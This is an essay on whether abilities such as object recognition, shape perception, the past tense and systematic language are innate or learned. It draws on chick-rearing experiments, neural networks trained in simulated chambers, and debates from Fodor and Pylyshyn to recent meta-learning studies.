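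The psychologist Iris Berent thinks many people will resist the idea of an innate number sense for poor reasons. In her experiments, people readily accepted that seeing, walking and emotions are innate, but denied that knowledge is. When asked to predict the result of a real experiment on number in newborns, they said the newborns would fail. She attributes this to the intuitions that innate traits belong to the body and that knowledge belongs to a separate mind. Her work is a good reason to distrust an immediate feeling that innate knowledge is absurd, but it provides no evidence about whether chicks have any, and she warns against assuming that they do.

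### The ducklings that heard themselves

Removing the obvious source of an ability does not rule out learning from a less obvious one. Mallard ducklings hatched in an incubator, without ever having heard a mother, show an apparently innate tendency to approach the mallard mother's call rather than another species' call. The developmental psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed, however, that ducklings begin to make sounds before they hatch. *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development* (Gottlieb, 1991) reports that ducklings that hear neither their own voices nor their siblings' lose their usual strong preference for their mother's call.

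Mallard ducklings are attracted mainly by the rhythm of the mallard call, about four notes a second, and their own calls contain this rhythm in an abstract form. Hearing their own calls also protects them from becoming attached to another species' call. Grossi, Duchesne and Maney (2026), in *Developmental and dynamic systems*, describe how silenced ducklings came to prefer a chicken's call after hearing it before hatching. Gottlieb later found that ducklings that hadn't heard their own kind of call could become attached to another species' call even when the mallard call was also available.

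Discussing the same result in *Origins of Knowledge*, Versace and Vallortigara (2015) stress instead that the duckling's hearing is tuned so that the small amount of experience it gets in the egg is enough. A nativist can therefore reasonably argue that the duckling is innately ready to learn the right call from very little, but must then accept that the preference itself depends on experience.

The ducklings also make it harder to argue that retinal waves don't count as experience. In both cases, an animal produces activity that shapes its own senses. A duckling's voice travels through the air back to its ears, and its siblings' voices come from outside it, whereas retinal waves never leave the nervous system. But this difference in where the stimulation comes from doesn't determine whether the brain learns from it.

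### Is "innate" an explanation?

Because of cases like these, Moore and Lewkowicz object to calling such abilities innate at all. They argue that raising an animal without a particular experience shows only that this experience is probably not directly involved, not that the ability develops without any experience. They also argue that a researcher who calls the ability innate may stop looking for its causes. They want researchers to treat every kind of stimulation as potentially crucial until an experiment rules it out. Grossi and colleagues similarly argue that no experiment can remove all experience, because the laboratory and the animal's own body are environments too.

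Spelke replies that this is an impossible standard. An animal cannot live without a beating heart, so no experiment could rule out the heartbeat as a source of stimulation. She argues that good experiments compare a hypothesis with reasonable alternatives. She also rejects Moore and Lewkowicz's definition of learning as any functional change that results from experience, because it would treat a change in thinking caused by a concussion from a fall as learning.

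Spelke and Kinzler (2009), in *Innateness, Learning, and Rationality*, had answered an earlier attack on the concept of innateness in a similar way. Innate means not learned, so anyone who says that children learn their language or learn to recognise their parents is already using the distinction between innate and learned. "Learned" describes a specific connection between experience and outcome, such as when children who hear French come to speak French and not Swahili.

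Spelke and Kinzler are right that the distinction makes sense, and Spelke is right that nobody can exclude every conceivable influence. But the alternatives that seem reasonable depend on what researchers have thought of. Before Gottlieb's experiments, few would have suspected that a duckling's own voice prepared it to recognise its mother, so a careful experimenter could have removed every known source of learning and overlooked this one.

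In her reply, Spelke also revises her definitions, calling a cognitive system innate if it already works on the infant's first informative encounters with the things it applies to, and learned if such encounters shape it. These definitions are clearer, but they do not settle the hardest cases. The duckling's preference may be innate if its system applies only to maternal calls, since hearing its own voice is not an encounter with one, but the preference is learned if the system applies to duck calls in general. If watching an object move smoothly teaches the chicks that objects follow continuous paths, their object permanence is partly learned even by Spelke's definition, although they never had to see an object disappear.

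Moore and Lewkowicz are right, however, that researchers still need to find out how such abilities develop. Retinal waves are a candidate explanation for object permanence. Researchers could test this by blocking or altering the waves before hatching and then giving the chicks the same search task. They would need to check that the chicks could still see normally, because a chick with damaged vision might fail to find the object even if it expected the object to be there.

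## Networks given the same visual experience as newborn chicks

A chick raised in a controlled chamber sees so little that researchers can simulate nearly all of it, train a network on similar images and give the network the same test as the chick. They cannot do this with children, because nobody has a full record of what a child has seen. *Reverse engineering the origins of visual intelligence* (Wood, Lee and colleagues, 2020) announced parallel experiments on chicks and artificial agents to find out how much of the ability to recognise objects is innate and what kind of learning produces the rest.

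The evidence from chicks alone does less to rule out learning for object recognition than for object permanence. Chicks searched for a hidden object without having seen anything hidden before, but a chick that recognises an object has usually watched it for days. The chick must have learned what that object looks like, but it is unclear whether it also had to learn how an object's appearance changes as the object turns.

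### A virtual copy of the chamber

The chick data come from an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. Thirty-five chicks each spent their first week with one virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. In the second week, each hour included a 20-minute trial, with the familiar object on one wall and an unfamiliar object on the opposite wall. The familiar object turned through one of 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new to the chick. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object, and each chick had 14 trials for each range.

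The chicks recognised their object from the familiar range and from all 11 new ones. They did so even when turning the object changed the image more than swapping it for the other object would have, so they were not just choosing the more familiar image. Because they did this so quickly, Wood concluded that "powerful, robust, and invariant object recognition machinery" is part of the newborn brain.

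Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, tested whether a network could learn the same ability from what the chamber had to offer. They used a digital twin, a virtual copy of the chamber:

1. They rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, with the same proportions and the same object on its walls.
2. A simulated agent moved to a random spot, keeping the object in the centre of its view. It then turned and tilted its head for about nine and a half seconds before setting off for another spot.
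3. A camera on the agent's head recorded colour images of 64 by 64 pixels. Most of the first networks trained on 10,000 images from one of the chicks' four rearing conditions, and later ones on 80,000.
4. The networks trained on these images without labels. The researchers then froze the weights.
5. The agent recorded images of both objects from all 12 ranges. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the objects apart from the network's activity, using labelled images from 11 ranges, and tested it on the remaining one. They repeated this for every range.

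The most chick-like networks learned from the order of the images. Views a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing, so the learning rule makes their representations more alike. Pandey, Wood and Wood, in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, a 2023 paper on the same chick data, give the error for the image at time *t* as:

Lₜ = −log [ (exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)/τ) + exp(s(zₜ, zₜ₊₂)/τ)) / Σ exp(s(zₜ, zₖ)/τ) ], where the sum covers every other image *k* in the batch

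Here *z* is the network's representation of an image, *s* is the similarity of two representations and τ is a constant, set at 0.5. Suppose a batch contains one image, the two that follow it and three unrelated ones. If the network represents all five as unlike the first image (*s* = 0), the error is −log(2/5), or about 0.92. If it represents the two that follow as identical to the first (*s* = 1) and the other three stay at 0, the error falls to about 0.18. The rule contains nothing about objects and would work equally well on sounds.

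### Scores before and after training

The first experiment used convolutional networks trained by five different methods, which scored between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Most of the networks that learned from image order matched or exceeded the chicks' average. But a network's score is the percentage of single images that the classifier labels correctly, while a chick's is the percentage of trials on which it stays longer near its own object. A chick can recognise its object and still move away from it, so equal scores do not imply equal ability.

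Pandey and colleagues also tested networks that had received no training at all. Only the classifier had learned anything in these cases.

| Convolutional network | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, learning from image order | 52.5 | 77.2 |
| 10 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 60.1 | 88.9 |
| 34 layers, learning from altered copies of single images | 76.1 | 80.3 |

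The smallest network started near chance and learned almost all of its ability from the chamber. The largest had most of its ability before training, which added only 4.2 points. The experiment therefore provides an existence proof for each side, showing that a network can learn this kind of recognition from a chick's surroundings and that architecture alone can provide most of it.

Transformers, which have less built-in structure suited to images than convolutional networks, also succeeded. In the 2023 study, they scored 7.3 points lower than a convolutional network with the same learning rule, and they improved steadily as the number of training images rose from none to 80,000. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a generic learner with no built-in knowledge of objects or space is sufficient for this task.

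Another network in the 2024 study succeeded without backpropagation, the standard learning rule. Each part of it learned from its own local measure of error. This partly answers the worry that brains might need more innate help than networks because brains have to use a weaker learning rule.

The networks needed only a realistic number of different images. If a visual system takes in ten images a second and a chick sleeps half the time, the chick receives about 430,000 images on its first day and 3 million in its first week. Even the networks that trained on 80,000 images had less than a fifth of the first day's total. However, the networks went through their images 100 times. Those that trained on 10,000 images therefore processed a million, which is still fewer than a chick receives in a week, but those that trained on 80,000 processed 8 million, which is more.

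### Whether chicks and networks find the same views difficult

Two learners can reach the same score in different ways, so Pandey and colleagues compared the chicks' errors with the networks'. They correlated the chicks' average score in each of the 12 ranges with each network's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the network's scores rose and fell across the ranges exactly in step with the chicks'.

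The chicks' scores were consistent. When the researchers split the chicks at random into two groups and compared the groups' scores across the 12 ranges, the reliability averaged 0.84. As a benchmark, the researchers used the typical correlation between one chick's scores and the average across all chicks. Every type of network that learned from image order reached or exceeded this benchmark, except the smallest transformer.

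This is better evidence of similarity than an overall score, but it is weak evidence that chicks learn as the networks do. The two objects may look more alike in some views, which would make those views difficult for any visual system, whether learned or innate. The researchers also averaged the chicks' scores over all the rearing conditions. This largely removes information about how the difficulty of a view depends on the views a particular chick had already seen, which is the most informative part of the pattern.

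A more revealing comparison would include untrained networks and a simple measure of how many pixels differ between images. If those predicted the chicks' errors just as well, the agreement would not depend on learning. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far the chicks and the networks use the same procedure, or whether either represents whole objects in three dimensions. Both might rely on smaller features that stay the same when the view changes.

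### From colour to shape

Chicks also distinguish shapes soon after hatching. Wood later raised each chick with one continuously rotating object that had a different shape and colour on each face. The chicks could distinguish, for example, an object with a purple circle and a yellow triangle from one with a purple triangle and a yellow circle.

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, simulated this chamber and trained transformers on 80,000 images from it. They then tested the networks on 16 objects, made by combining four shapes with four colours. For each pair of objects, they calculated how similar the network's representations *a* and *b* were:

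similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This number is 1 when the two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. A network's shape score is its average similarity for objects that share a shape, and its colour score is the average for objects that share a colour. The table gives the shape score first and the colour score second.

| Training images | 3 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
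|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| Free exploration of the chamber | 0.62 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.82 / 0.03 |
| The same images in shuffled order | 0.18 / 0.85 | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.21 / 0.60 |
| No head movements | 0.55 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.21 |
| Agent jumps from place to place | 0.44 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.23 |
| Agent jumps, only nearer or farther | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.23 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.25 |
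| Agent jumps, only left or right | 0.86 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.22 |

Untrained transformers grouped the objects by colour. After free exploration of a room containing a single object, they grouped new objects by shape. The most important control shuffled the images, which kept the same shapes and colours but changed their order. Networks trained on the shuffled images did not learn to group by shape, so the original networks must have been learning from the way one view leads to the next.

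When the agent's movements were more limited, the larger networks stopped relying on colour but did not start relying on shape. The three-layer network still sometimes learned shape from these limited views, but less often. Pandey and colleagues trained ten more copies of it on jumps to the left and right, and four learned shape, compared with nine out of ten after free exploration. A one-layer transformer failed to learn shape even after free exploration.

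The networks' test also differs from the chicks'. The chicks had to tell apart two objects with the same two shapes and the same two colours, which requires keeping track of both shape and colour. A transformer that largely ignores colour might do badly on that task. The experiment shows that a network can learn to sort by shape in a chick's surroundings, but not that it learns to do everything the chicks did.

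### What the networks had that the chicks did not

The networks were trained on views from a simulated agent, not on recordings of what real chicks saw. The agent visited random locations throughout the chamber and looked around thoroughly at each one, whereas a real chick may spend hours in one corner. Pandey and colleagues say in both papers that they sampled the range of views available in the chamber, not the experience of a particular chick. They present the results as a baseline for what can be learned there. In the 2024 paper, they suggest linking the virtual camera to the movements of a real chick's head.

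That is a reasonable baseline for the recognition task, but the difference could change the result for shape. The larger transformers failed when the agent moved less freely, so they might not learn shape from a real chick's views if chicks explore less than the agent did. The programmers also made the agent keep the object in view while it walked. In a chick, the same behaviour might come from an innate tendency to watch conspicuous objects, so the simulation may already include some of what a nativist would call innate.

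The shape networks also had the advantage of training on images that a program had randomly blurred, cropped, flipped, turned grey or recoloured. Pandey and colleagues tested how much these changes mattered, using video from adults' head cameras. Without the changes, a six-layer transformer still grouped objects by colour, with a shape score of 0.05 and a colour score of 0.92. Random recolouring alone changed these scores to 0.81 and 0.13, and random greying had a similar effect. The networks apparently learned to rely on shape partly because the program had made colour unreliable.

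Pandey and colleagues answer that eyes do something similar. About 95 per cent of the light receptors in a human retina are rods, which do not detect colour, and the colour-sensitive cones are concentrated near the centre. When the researchers replaced the artificial changes with a filter that left only a small central patch in colour, transformers with at least three layers mostly learned to group objects by shape. With a much larger patch, they grouped them by colour. This is a good answer for humans, but the filter imitated a human eye and the video came from adults. Chickens have more cones than rods, so researchers would need to repeat the test with a model of a chick's eye and images from the chamber.

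This objection applies less to the recognition networks. Some of the first ones trained on altered images, but the later ones learned from the order of unaltered images.

The two papers also treat convolutional networks differently. In 2024, Pandey and colleagues began by treating them as examples of what they called direct-fit, or empiricist, learners, although they went on to measure how much the architecture contributed. In 2025, they said these networks are not generic, because convolution builds in strong assumptions about how images are organised. These assumptions mattered in the shape experiment, where a convolutional network had a shape score of at least 0.94 in every condition except the shuffled one, including those in which most of the transformers failed.

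The 2024 paper offers two answers. The first, that transformers also succeed at recognition, is convincing for that task. The second is that a general learner might develop a convolution-like structure before hatching, by learning from retinal waves. Simulated networks have developed this kind of structure from such waves, but nobody has shown that chicks' visual systems develop this way. In any case, an assumption about the layout of images is very different from innate knowledge of objects, so even the convolutional networks are evidence against the strongest nativist claims about what recognition requires.

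### The help of a labelled classifier

The classifier is the most serious reason to doubt the recognition scores. It learned from labelled images of both objects, whereas the chicks received no labels and had never seen the unfamiliar object before the tests. Pandey and colleagues reply that the classifier only reads out information the network already represents. They also point out that performance stayed well above chance when the classifier was trained on a single range of viewpoints.

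Both points are true, but the classifier makes the networks' task different from the chicks'. Pandey and colleagues gave the same test to other networks, which they had trained on video of adults in daily life. These networks had never received images of the chamber or its objects, yet they generally did about as well as those trained in the chamber. The score therefore measures how useful a network's representations are for telling two objects apart, not whether the network recognises one of them as familiar, as the chicks did.

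Pandey and colleagues also ran a test without labels. They added a component that learned to reconstruct images of the familiar object, then compared its errors on the familiar and unfamiliar objects. The errors were reliably larger for the unfamiliar object in the convolutional network and in three of the four transformers. This test is much closer to the chicks' task and weakens the objection.

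However, the differences were small. The reported statistics imply that the average errors differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, an image of the familiar object would have a smaller error than an image of the other object only about 57 per cent of the time. A chick that looks at both objects for 20 minutes could add up many small differences, so even a weak signal might be enough. But this result is much less impressive than a classifier's score of 80 or 90 per cent.

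### Artificial chicks that have to choose

Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals*, gave networks virtual bodies and let them control their own movements. These simulated animals had to approach one of the objects, so they did not need a classifier. The test's name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human in conversation. An artificial chick passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from that of real chicks.

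In the chick experiment, each of 35 chicks saw one object turning in front of one background for five days. Because the object and background always appeared together, a learner that only registered which features go together might treat them as a single thing. The chicks then chose between their object and a new one, shown in front of familiar or unfamiliar backgrounds and from three viewing angles. They recognised their object in all these conditions.

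The artificial chicks lived in a copy of the chamber and received a reward in proportion to how much of their view the object filled. Nearly all learned to approach the object, but none learned to recognise it independently of the background. When both objects appeared in front of the same familiar background, the basic agents did no better than chance.

Garimella and colleagues tried larger networks, a network with memory, an artificial retina that responds to change, and ten times as much training. They also tried visual networks pretrained by other researchers on huge collections of images. No version passed. Some of the pretrained networks did separate the object from the background internally, so Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble learning which features to use. In the recognition experiments, the classifier trained on labels had solved that problem.

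An earlier test of the same kind compared how well chicks and artificial agents recognised an object from new angles. Almost all the chicks succeeded, but the agents tended to recognise the object only from familiar angles. The success of networks with a classifier therefore does not show that a complete artificial chick could learn to behave like a real one.

The reward may partly explain this result. The object and background always appeared together during training, so an agent would have received the same reward for approaching either one. Real chicks may have an innate tendency to become attached to things that move separately from their surroundings. Garimella and colleagues suggest that newborns use motion to separate objects from backgrounds, and call this a "primitive" of object perception.

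### How to tell learning from innateness in chicks

Pandey and colleagues think the 2024 results mean Wood's original conclusion should be revised. They argue that the newborn brain contains general machinery for learning from changes over time, and that this is enough to explain how chicks recognise objects. The networks' success weakens the argument that chicks' experience is so poor that their object features must be innate. But it cannot establish that chicks actually learn this way, which is an origin claim.

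A result helps to decide between the two explanations only if they predict it with different probabilities:

odds of learning after the result = odds before × P(result if learned) / P(result if innate)

Whether recognition is learned or innate, a chick should recognise its object after a normal week in the chamber, so success barely changes the odds between the two explanations. Suppose instead that chicks fail under some unusual rearing condition, and that this failure has a probability of 0.8 if recognition is learned and 0.2 if it is innate. The failure then makes the odds that recognition is learned four times as high. The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows why matching failures are more informative than matching successes.

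Chicks do fail in ways that suggest learning. If an object moves too fast while a chick is getting to know it, the chick's representation of the object is distorted in the direction of motion. If the object moves unevenly, chicks struggle even with simple tests of colour and shape. The networks' failure with shuffled images resembles the second result, since both learners depend on smooth sequences of views. The distortion is especially good evidence of learning because the error reflects the motion the chick saw. Damage to an innate ability could explain a general failure, but would not obviously produce an error in that direction.

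In another test, chicks raised with line drawings as their only objects did not learn to recognise them reliably, even though, as Wood and Wood note, the walls, floor and grain all had visible surfaces. Pandey and colleagues report that transformers trained in the same environments as chicks reproduced the chicks' successes and failures at recognition, while convolutional networks did not. This supports the idea that chicks learn somewhat like transformers. The match is also harder to explain as a general effect of difficult images, since the two kinds of network gave different results after training in the same environments.

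A harder test for a network that learns only from continuous views would be to match, under the same conditions, the chicks that Wood and Wood raised with only three still images of an object. Those chicks could still get smoothly changing views by walking around, but the object itself never turned smoothly.

Comparing how quickly chicks and networks learn would provide further evidence. The recognition score of one convolutional network rose with the number of different training images and levelled off at around 20,000, the equivalent of about 33 minutes of continuous viewing at ten images a second. Wood tested the 2013 chicks only after a full week, so there is no such curve for them. Researchers could test different groups of chicks after an hour, a day and several days. They would have to allow for the time a chick needs to become attached to its object. They would also have to compare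 chicks of the same age that had spent different amounts of time in the light, because otherwise improvement due to growth could look like learning.

The most convincing test would be to predict the results of a rearing condition that nobody has tried. So far, researchers have compared the networks with existing chick data, which leaves room to choose the designs and training methods that fit best. The shape experiments suggest one suitable condition, in which chicks could view an object from only one distance. When the agent was restricted in this way, the convolutional network learned to group by shape but the larger transformers did not.

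Researchers could raise chicks in a narrow strip alongside the screen, where the chicks could walk left and right but hardly move closer or farther away. The researchers would first have to simulate this chamber, because real chicks walk smoothly while the agent in that experiment jumped. Suppose the transformers still failed in the simulation. If the chicks failed too, and could otherwise see normally, this would be strong evidence that chicks learn to perceive shape from varied views. If the chicks succeeded, the transformers would be poor models of how chicks acquire the ability, but the result wouldn't show whether shape perception is innate or learned by a system with more built-in spatial structure.

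## What a network's failure shows

Nativists have often taken networks' failures as evidence of innateness. If a network with no built-in grammar can't learn a rule that every child learns, the child presumably has something the network lacks. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) describes critics' argument that networks don't start with the right building blocks for thought, and that their poor results after training suggest they can't acquire those building blocks from data either.

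One success can refute a necessity claim, but a failure applies only to the architecture, objective and training data that were tested. We would expect networks to fail if the claim were true, but they also often fail when it is false, because most designs have weaknesses unrelated to innateness.

The earlier calculation shows how lopsided this is. It began with a probability of 0.5 that a child could not learn the competence, which gave a belief in innateness of 0.70. Suppose that a network is certain to fail if the competence is unlearnable, and has a 0.8 chance of failing even if it is learnable. After one failure, the probability of unlearnability is:

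u = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

One failure raises belief in innateness from 0.70 to 0.73, whereas a success under fair conditions would lower it to 0.40. Ten independent failures would raise it to 0.94. But ten versions of the same design tend to fail for the same reason, so the later failures add little.

If an empiricist claims that a particular network, given particular data, is enough to explain what a child learns, one clear failure refutes the claim.

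### From one kind of network to every learner

Clark discusses two attempts in 2001 to draw a broader conclusion. In one, a review of a book critical of nativism, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that criticizing the evidence for the poverty of the stimulus was beside the point. Empiricists needed facts that made their own account plausible, and he knew of none. Clark accepts that nativist theories will be the best available until someone produces a good empiricist one, but adds that nobody will try if they believe it is impossible. Fodor's argument is a reasonable way to compare theories at a given time, but it has to be made again whenever the models improve, so it can't support a claim of necessity.

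Stephen Crain and Paul Pietroski made the stronger claim that learning mechanisms relying on error-correction rules such as backpropagation "do not generalize beyond the training set". Clark read them as extending the limits of networks to all statistical learning. He shared their doubts about networks but replied that networks are "merely one possibility among many", and his own programs used other statistical methods. He also argued that a flaw in one program matters to the wider debate only if there is a principled reason to think all similar programs must share it. Crain and Pietroski's main example was a network from 1986, and its later history supports Clark.

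### The English past tense

David Rumelhart and James McClelland built that network to produce the past tense of English verbs. Regular verbs take an ending whose sound depends on the sound before it, as in "sacked", "sagged" and "patted". Irregular verbs, such as "sing" and "go", have to be learned individually or in small groups.

The network had a fixed number of inputs, so Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word as an unordered set of three-sound pieces. With # marking the edge of a word, "cat" becomes #ca, cat and at#. They broke these pieces down into features of sounds, such as being a vowel. A single layer of adjustable weights connected the features of the verb to those of its past tense. Because the output was a set of features and not a word, they drew up a list of likely answers for each test verb and chose the one that best matched the output.

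In 1988 Steven Pinker and Alan Prince published a rebuttal that turned many linguists against networks for decades. They estimated that the network preferred the correct form for only about 67 per cent of verbs. It produced blends such as "ated", which children rarely say, and made "pang" the past tense of "ping", whereas children tend to make the opposite mistake of adding "-ed" to irregular verbs, as in "comed". Part of the problem was that the network represented each word as a set of three-sound pieces. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which consist of the same pieces, so the network could not have distinguished them. Pinker and Prince proposed that people form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory.

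Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, tried again with a network design from machine translation. Their network reads the sounds of a verb in order and produces the past tense one sound at a time. It got 98.9 per cent of regular verbs right when tested on ones it had not seen in training. It made no blends, and when it got an unfamiliar irregular verb wrong, it always gave a regular form such as "throwed". For comparison, they trained a rule-based program with built-in knowledge of sound features. That program got every regular verb right but no irregular ones, not even those in its training data.

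Kirov and Cotterell changed the architecture and also used more data, 4,039 verbs compared with Rumelhart and McClelland's 506. Neither change added a rule for "-ed" or a separate memory for exceptions. Reading sounds in order is useful for any kind of sequence, and the newer network had less built in in one respect, because it learned its own representation of sounds. The 1986 failure therefore came at least partly from a poor way of encoding words, and it is very little evidence of what children need. Even if later networks had kept failing, that would have supported innateness only indirectly, because the dispute was mainly about whether the mind uses rules, and children might learn those rules.

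Kirov and Cotterell's network succeeded, but it received each verb already paired with its past tense, which nobody does for a child. They also reported that its answers for invented verbs matched people's slightly better than the rule-based program's did. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained 20 copies of the network from different random starting weights. All did well on real verbs, but for regular forms of invented verbs, their correlation with people's answers ranged from 0.15 to 0.56. Even when Corkery and colleagues pooled the answers of 50 copies, treating each as one speaker, the fit was worse than an older rule-based model's. These results count against the network as a theory of how speakers form the past tense, but not against the claim that a general learner can master it.

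### Recombining familiar parts

The longest-running argument of this kind began in 1988, when Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They called this property systematicity. If thoughts consist of symbols that can change places, a mind that can form one of these thoughts can automatically form the other, but nothing about a network guarantees this.

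Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, stress that the challenge was a demand for an explanation, not a prediction that networks would fail. They imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could store them as a list and use them perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker has all four. This is a fair reading of the original argument, and it means the argument alone can't establish innateness, because even if minds work with symbols, they may have learned to do so.

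Later researchers found ways to measure systematicity. In one test from the SCAN benchmark, a network learns to carry out commands such as "walk twice", but encounters "jump" only by itself. It must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". An ordinary transformer gets nearly all of them wrong. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used standard transformer components but trained the network on words whose meanings kept changing, so that it had to work them out from examples. The table gives the error rates, including those on COGS, a benchmark in which networks translate sentences into logical formulas.

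| Test | Ordinary training | Practice with changing meanings |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new uses of "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Lake and Baroni also compared a network with people. They trained it on 100,000 episodes, each with its own small invented language. In one such language, "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means "three times", so "dax fep" means three red circles. In each episode, the network received up to 14 examples and had to interpret new phrases. They then froze its weights and tested it on a language they had left out of its training. People answered correctly 80.7 per cent of the time and the network 82.4 per cent, although its training had also included imitations of typical human mistakes.

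It is harder to say whether this change added the disputed structure. Lake and Baroni say that the network's systematicity is "induced from data", while Loo and colleagues say that the method builds compositionality (the ability to combine meanings by rule) into the training. Both descriptions are accurate, because the architecture contains no rules for combining words but the researchers generated every practice language from such rules. Lake and Baroni concede that no child gets this kind of practice, but suggest that other kinds may help children improve. If the training represents evolution instead of childhood, the trained network models a learner with an innate bias. Either way, the result undermines the view that the standard architecture prevented systematicity.

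The success was also narrower than one would expect from the scores. Lake and Baroni reported that the networks got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that required longer outputs than those in training. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argued that Lake and Baroni's framework severely lacks compositionality. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network could learn a word meaning "repeat" for two to eight repetitions, the range it had practised, but not for one or nine. When they trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn rules of that length.

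Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found that the transformer failed even within the range it had practised. They gave it examples of one rule that reverses the order of its parts and another that preserves that order, then asked it to apply the first, the second and the first again. It never gave the right answer, although it answered both parts of the problem correctly in 98.8 per cent of cases when asked about them separately.

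This is strong evidence that Lake and Baroni's method doesn't guarantee systematic behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that a general learner couldn't be systematic, because Willkomm and colleagues tested only two architectures, both trained by that method. They acknowledge that other designs or biases might succeed. No one has given people the same problems, so we don't know how much the network's mistakes differ from ours.

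### Symbolic structure that nobody built in

Other recent work suggests that networks can acquire some of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought they lacked. Loo and colleagues tested large language models on a task in which people learn the meaning of an invented word from labelled examples. For instance, "wudsy" might mean "blue or small, but not both". GPT-4 was about as accurate as people. A smaller model, which the researchers tuned on some of the human answers, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the rest. It matched people's learning more closely than the best existing models, which start with logical operators such as "and" and "not".

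The models struggled with rules that relate an object to others in its group, such as "the same colour as another object". People also found many of these rules harder, and the models are now old, so the failure is weak evidence about what networks can learn. The models differed from earlier networks that did badly at logic mainly in scale. Nobody built logical operators into them, but they were trained on vast amounts of text by people who already used such operators, so the result doesn't show that an infant could acquire them from experience.

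McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside networks for the structure itself. If a network represented a sentence by simply adding up numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. In 1990 Paul Smolensky had proposed a way to design networks that avoid this, by binding each word to its role:

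E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here *fᵢ* is a list of numbers that represents a word, and *rᵢ* is a list that represents its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a different result for each pairing of word and role. *W* and *b* convert the total into the network's own format, *E*.

The researchers fitted this equation to the internal activity of small networks and seven large language models, none of which was designed this way. When they replaced a network's own representations with the equation's output, its behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

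Training can therefore produce structure that binds words to roles. This weakens any argument that networks can't have such structure because they don't start with it. It doesn't fully answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network that represents the parts of a sentence may still fail to apply rules to them consistently, and because the equation doesn't explain why training leads to this structure.

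### When failure carries weight

A failure is more informative when many different kinds of learner share it. The learners should differ in their objectives and learning methods as well as their architectures, because a change of objective alone helped transformers learn the structural rule for English questions. Researchers should also train several copies of each learner from different random starts, because Corkery and colleagues' networks behaved very differently from one start to the next.

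The network's training data must also match the animal's experience, since a lack of information could explain the failure by itself. The Newborn Embodied Turing Test comes close to meeting this condition, but its artificial chicks may still have failed because of the reward the researchers chose.

The most useful evidence comes from repairing the failure with one specific addition. Kirov and Cotterell suggest using networks without linguistic knowledge as a baseline, so that their failures point to biases that researchers can add and test. Linzen, in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, likewise asks whether learners fail without a proposed innate constraint and whether adding it helps. The networks compared must differ only in that addition. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, complain that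 researchers usually compare networks that differ in architecture, learning rule and objective at once, so nobody can tell which difference mattered.

The tree-based network that learned the question rule is a good example of a controlled repair, because it failed when the trees were incorrect. But changing the objective also helped transformers, without any trees. A repair shows that an addition is sufficient for that network, but it supports a necessity claim only if more general changes don't work as well. The same limit applies to Piloto and colleagues' object-based model.

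Finally, **the network's errors should differ from the animal's in the way the missing structure predicts**. If children have an innate preference for structural rules, a network without one should move the wrong auxiliary, and a network that gains one should stop doing so. Garbled output would be much less informative. Linzen reports that in early experiments the tree-based network's remaining mistakes resembled those of children, which is the kind of match to look for. Unusual errors aren't enough, however, since blends such as "ated" disappeared once networks had a better way of reading words.

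A failure that met all four conditions would be good evidence that an animal needs a certain structure to learn the competence. But the structure might not be innate, since the animal could have acquired it from earlier experience, as Lake and Baroni's network did through practice. Researchers could give the artificial chicks a built-in tendency to group things that move together, and see whether they then recognise objects against new backgrounds. If that worked where more general changes had failed, the next step would be to test whether real chicks group things this way the first time they see anything move.
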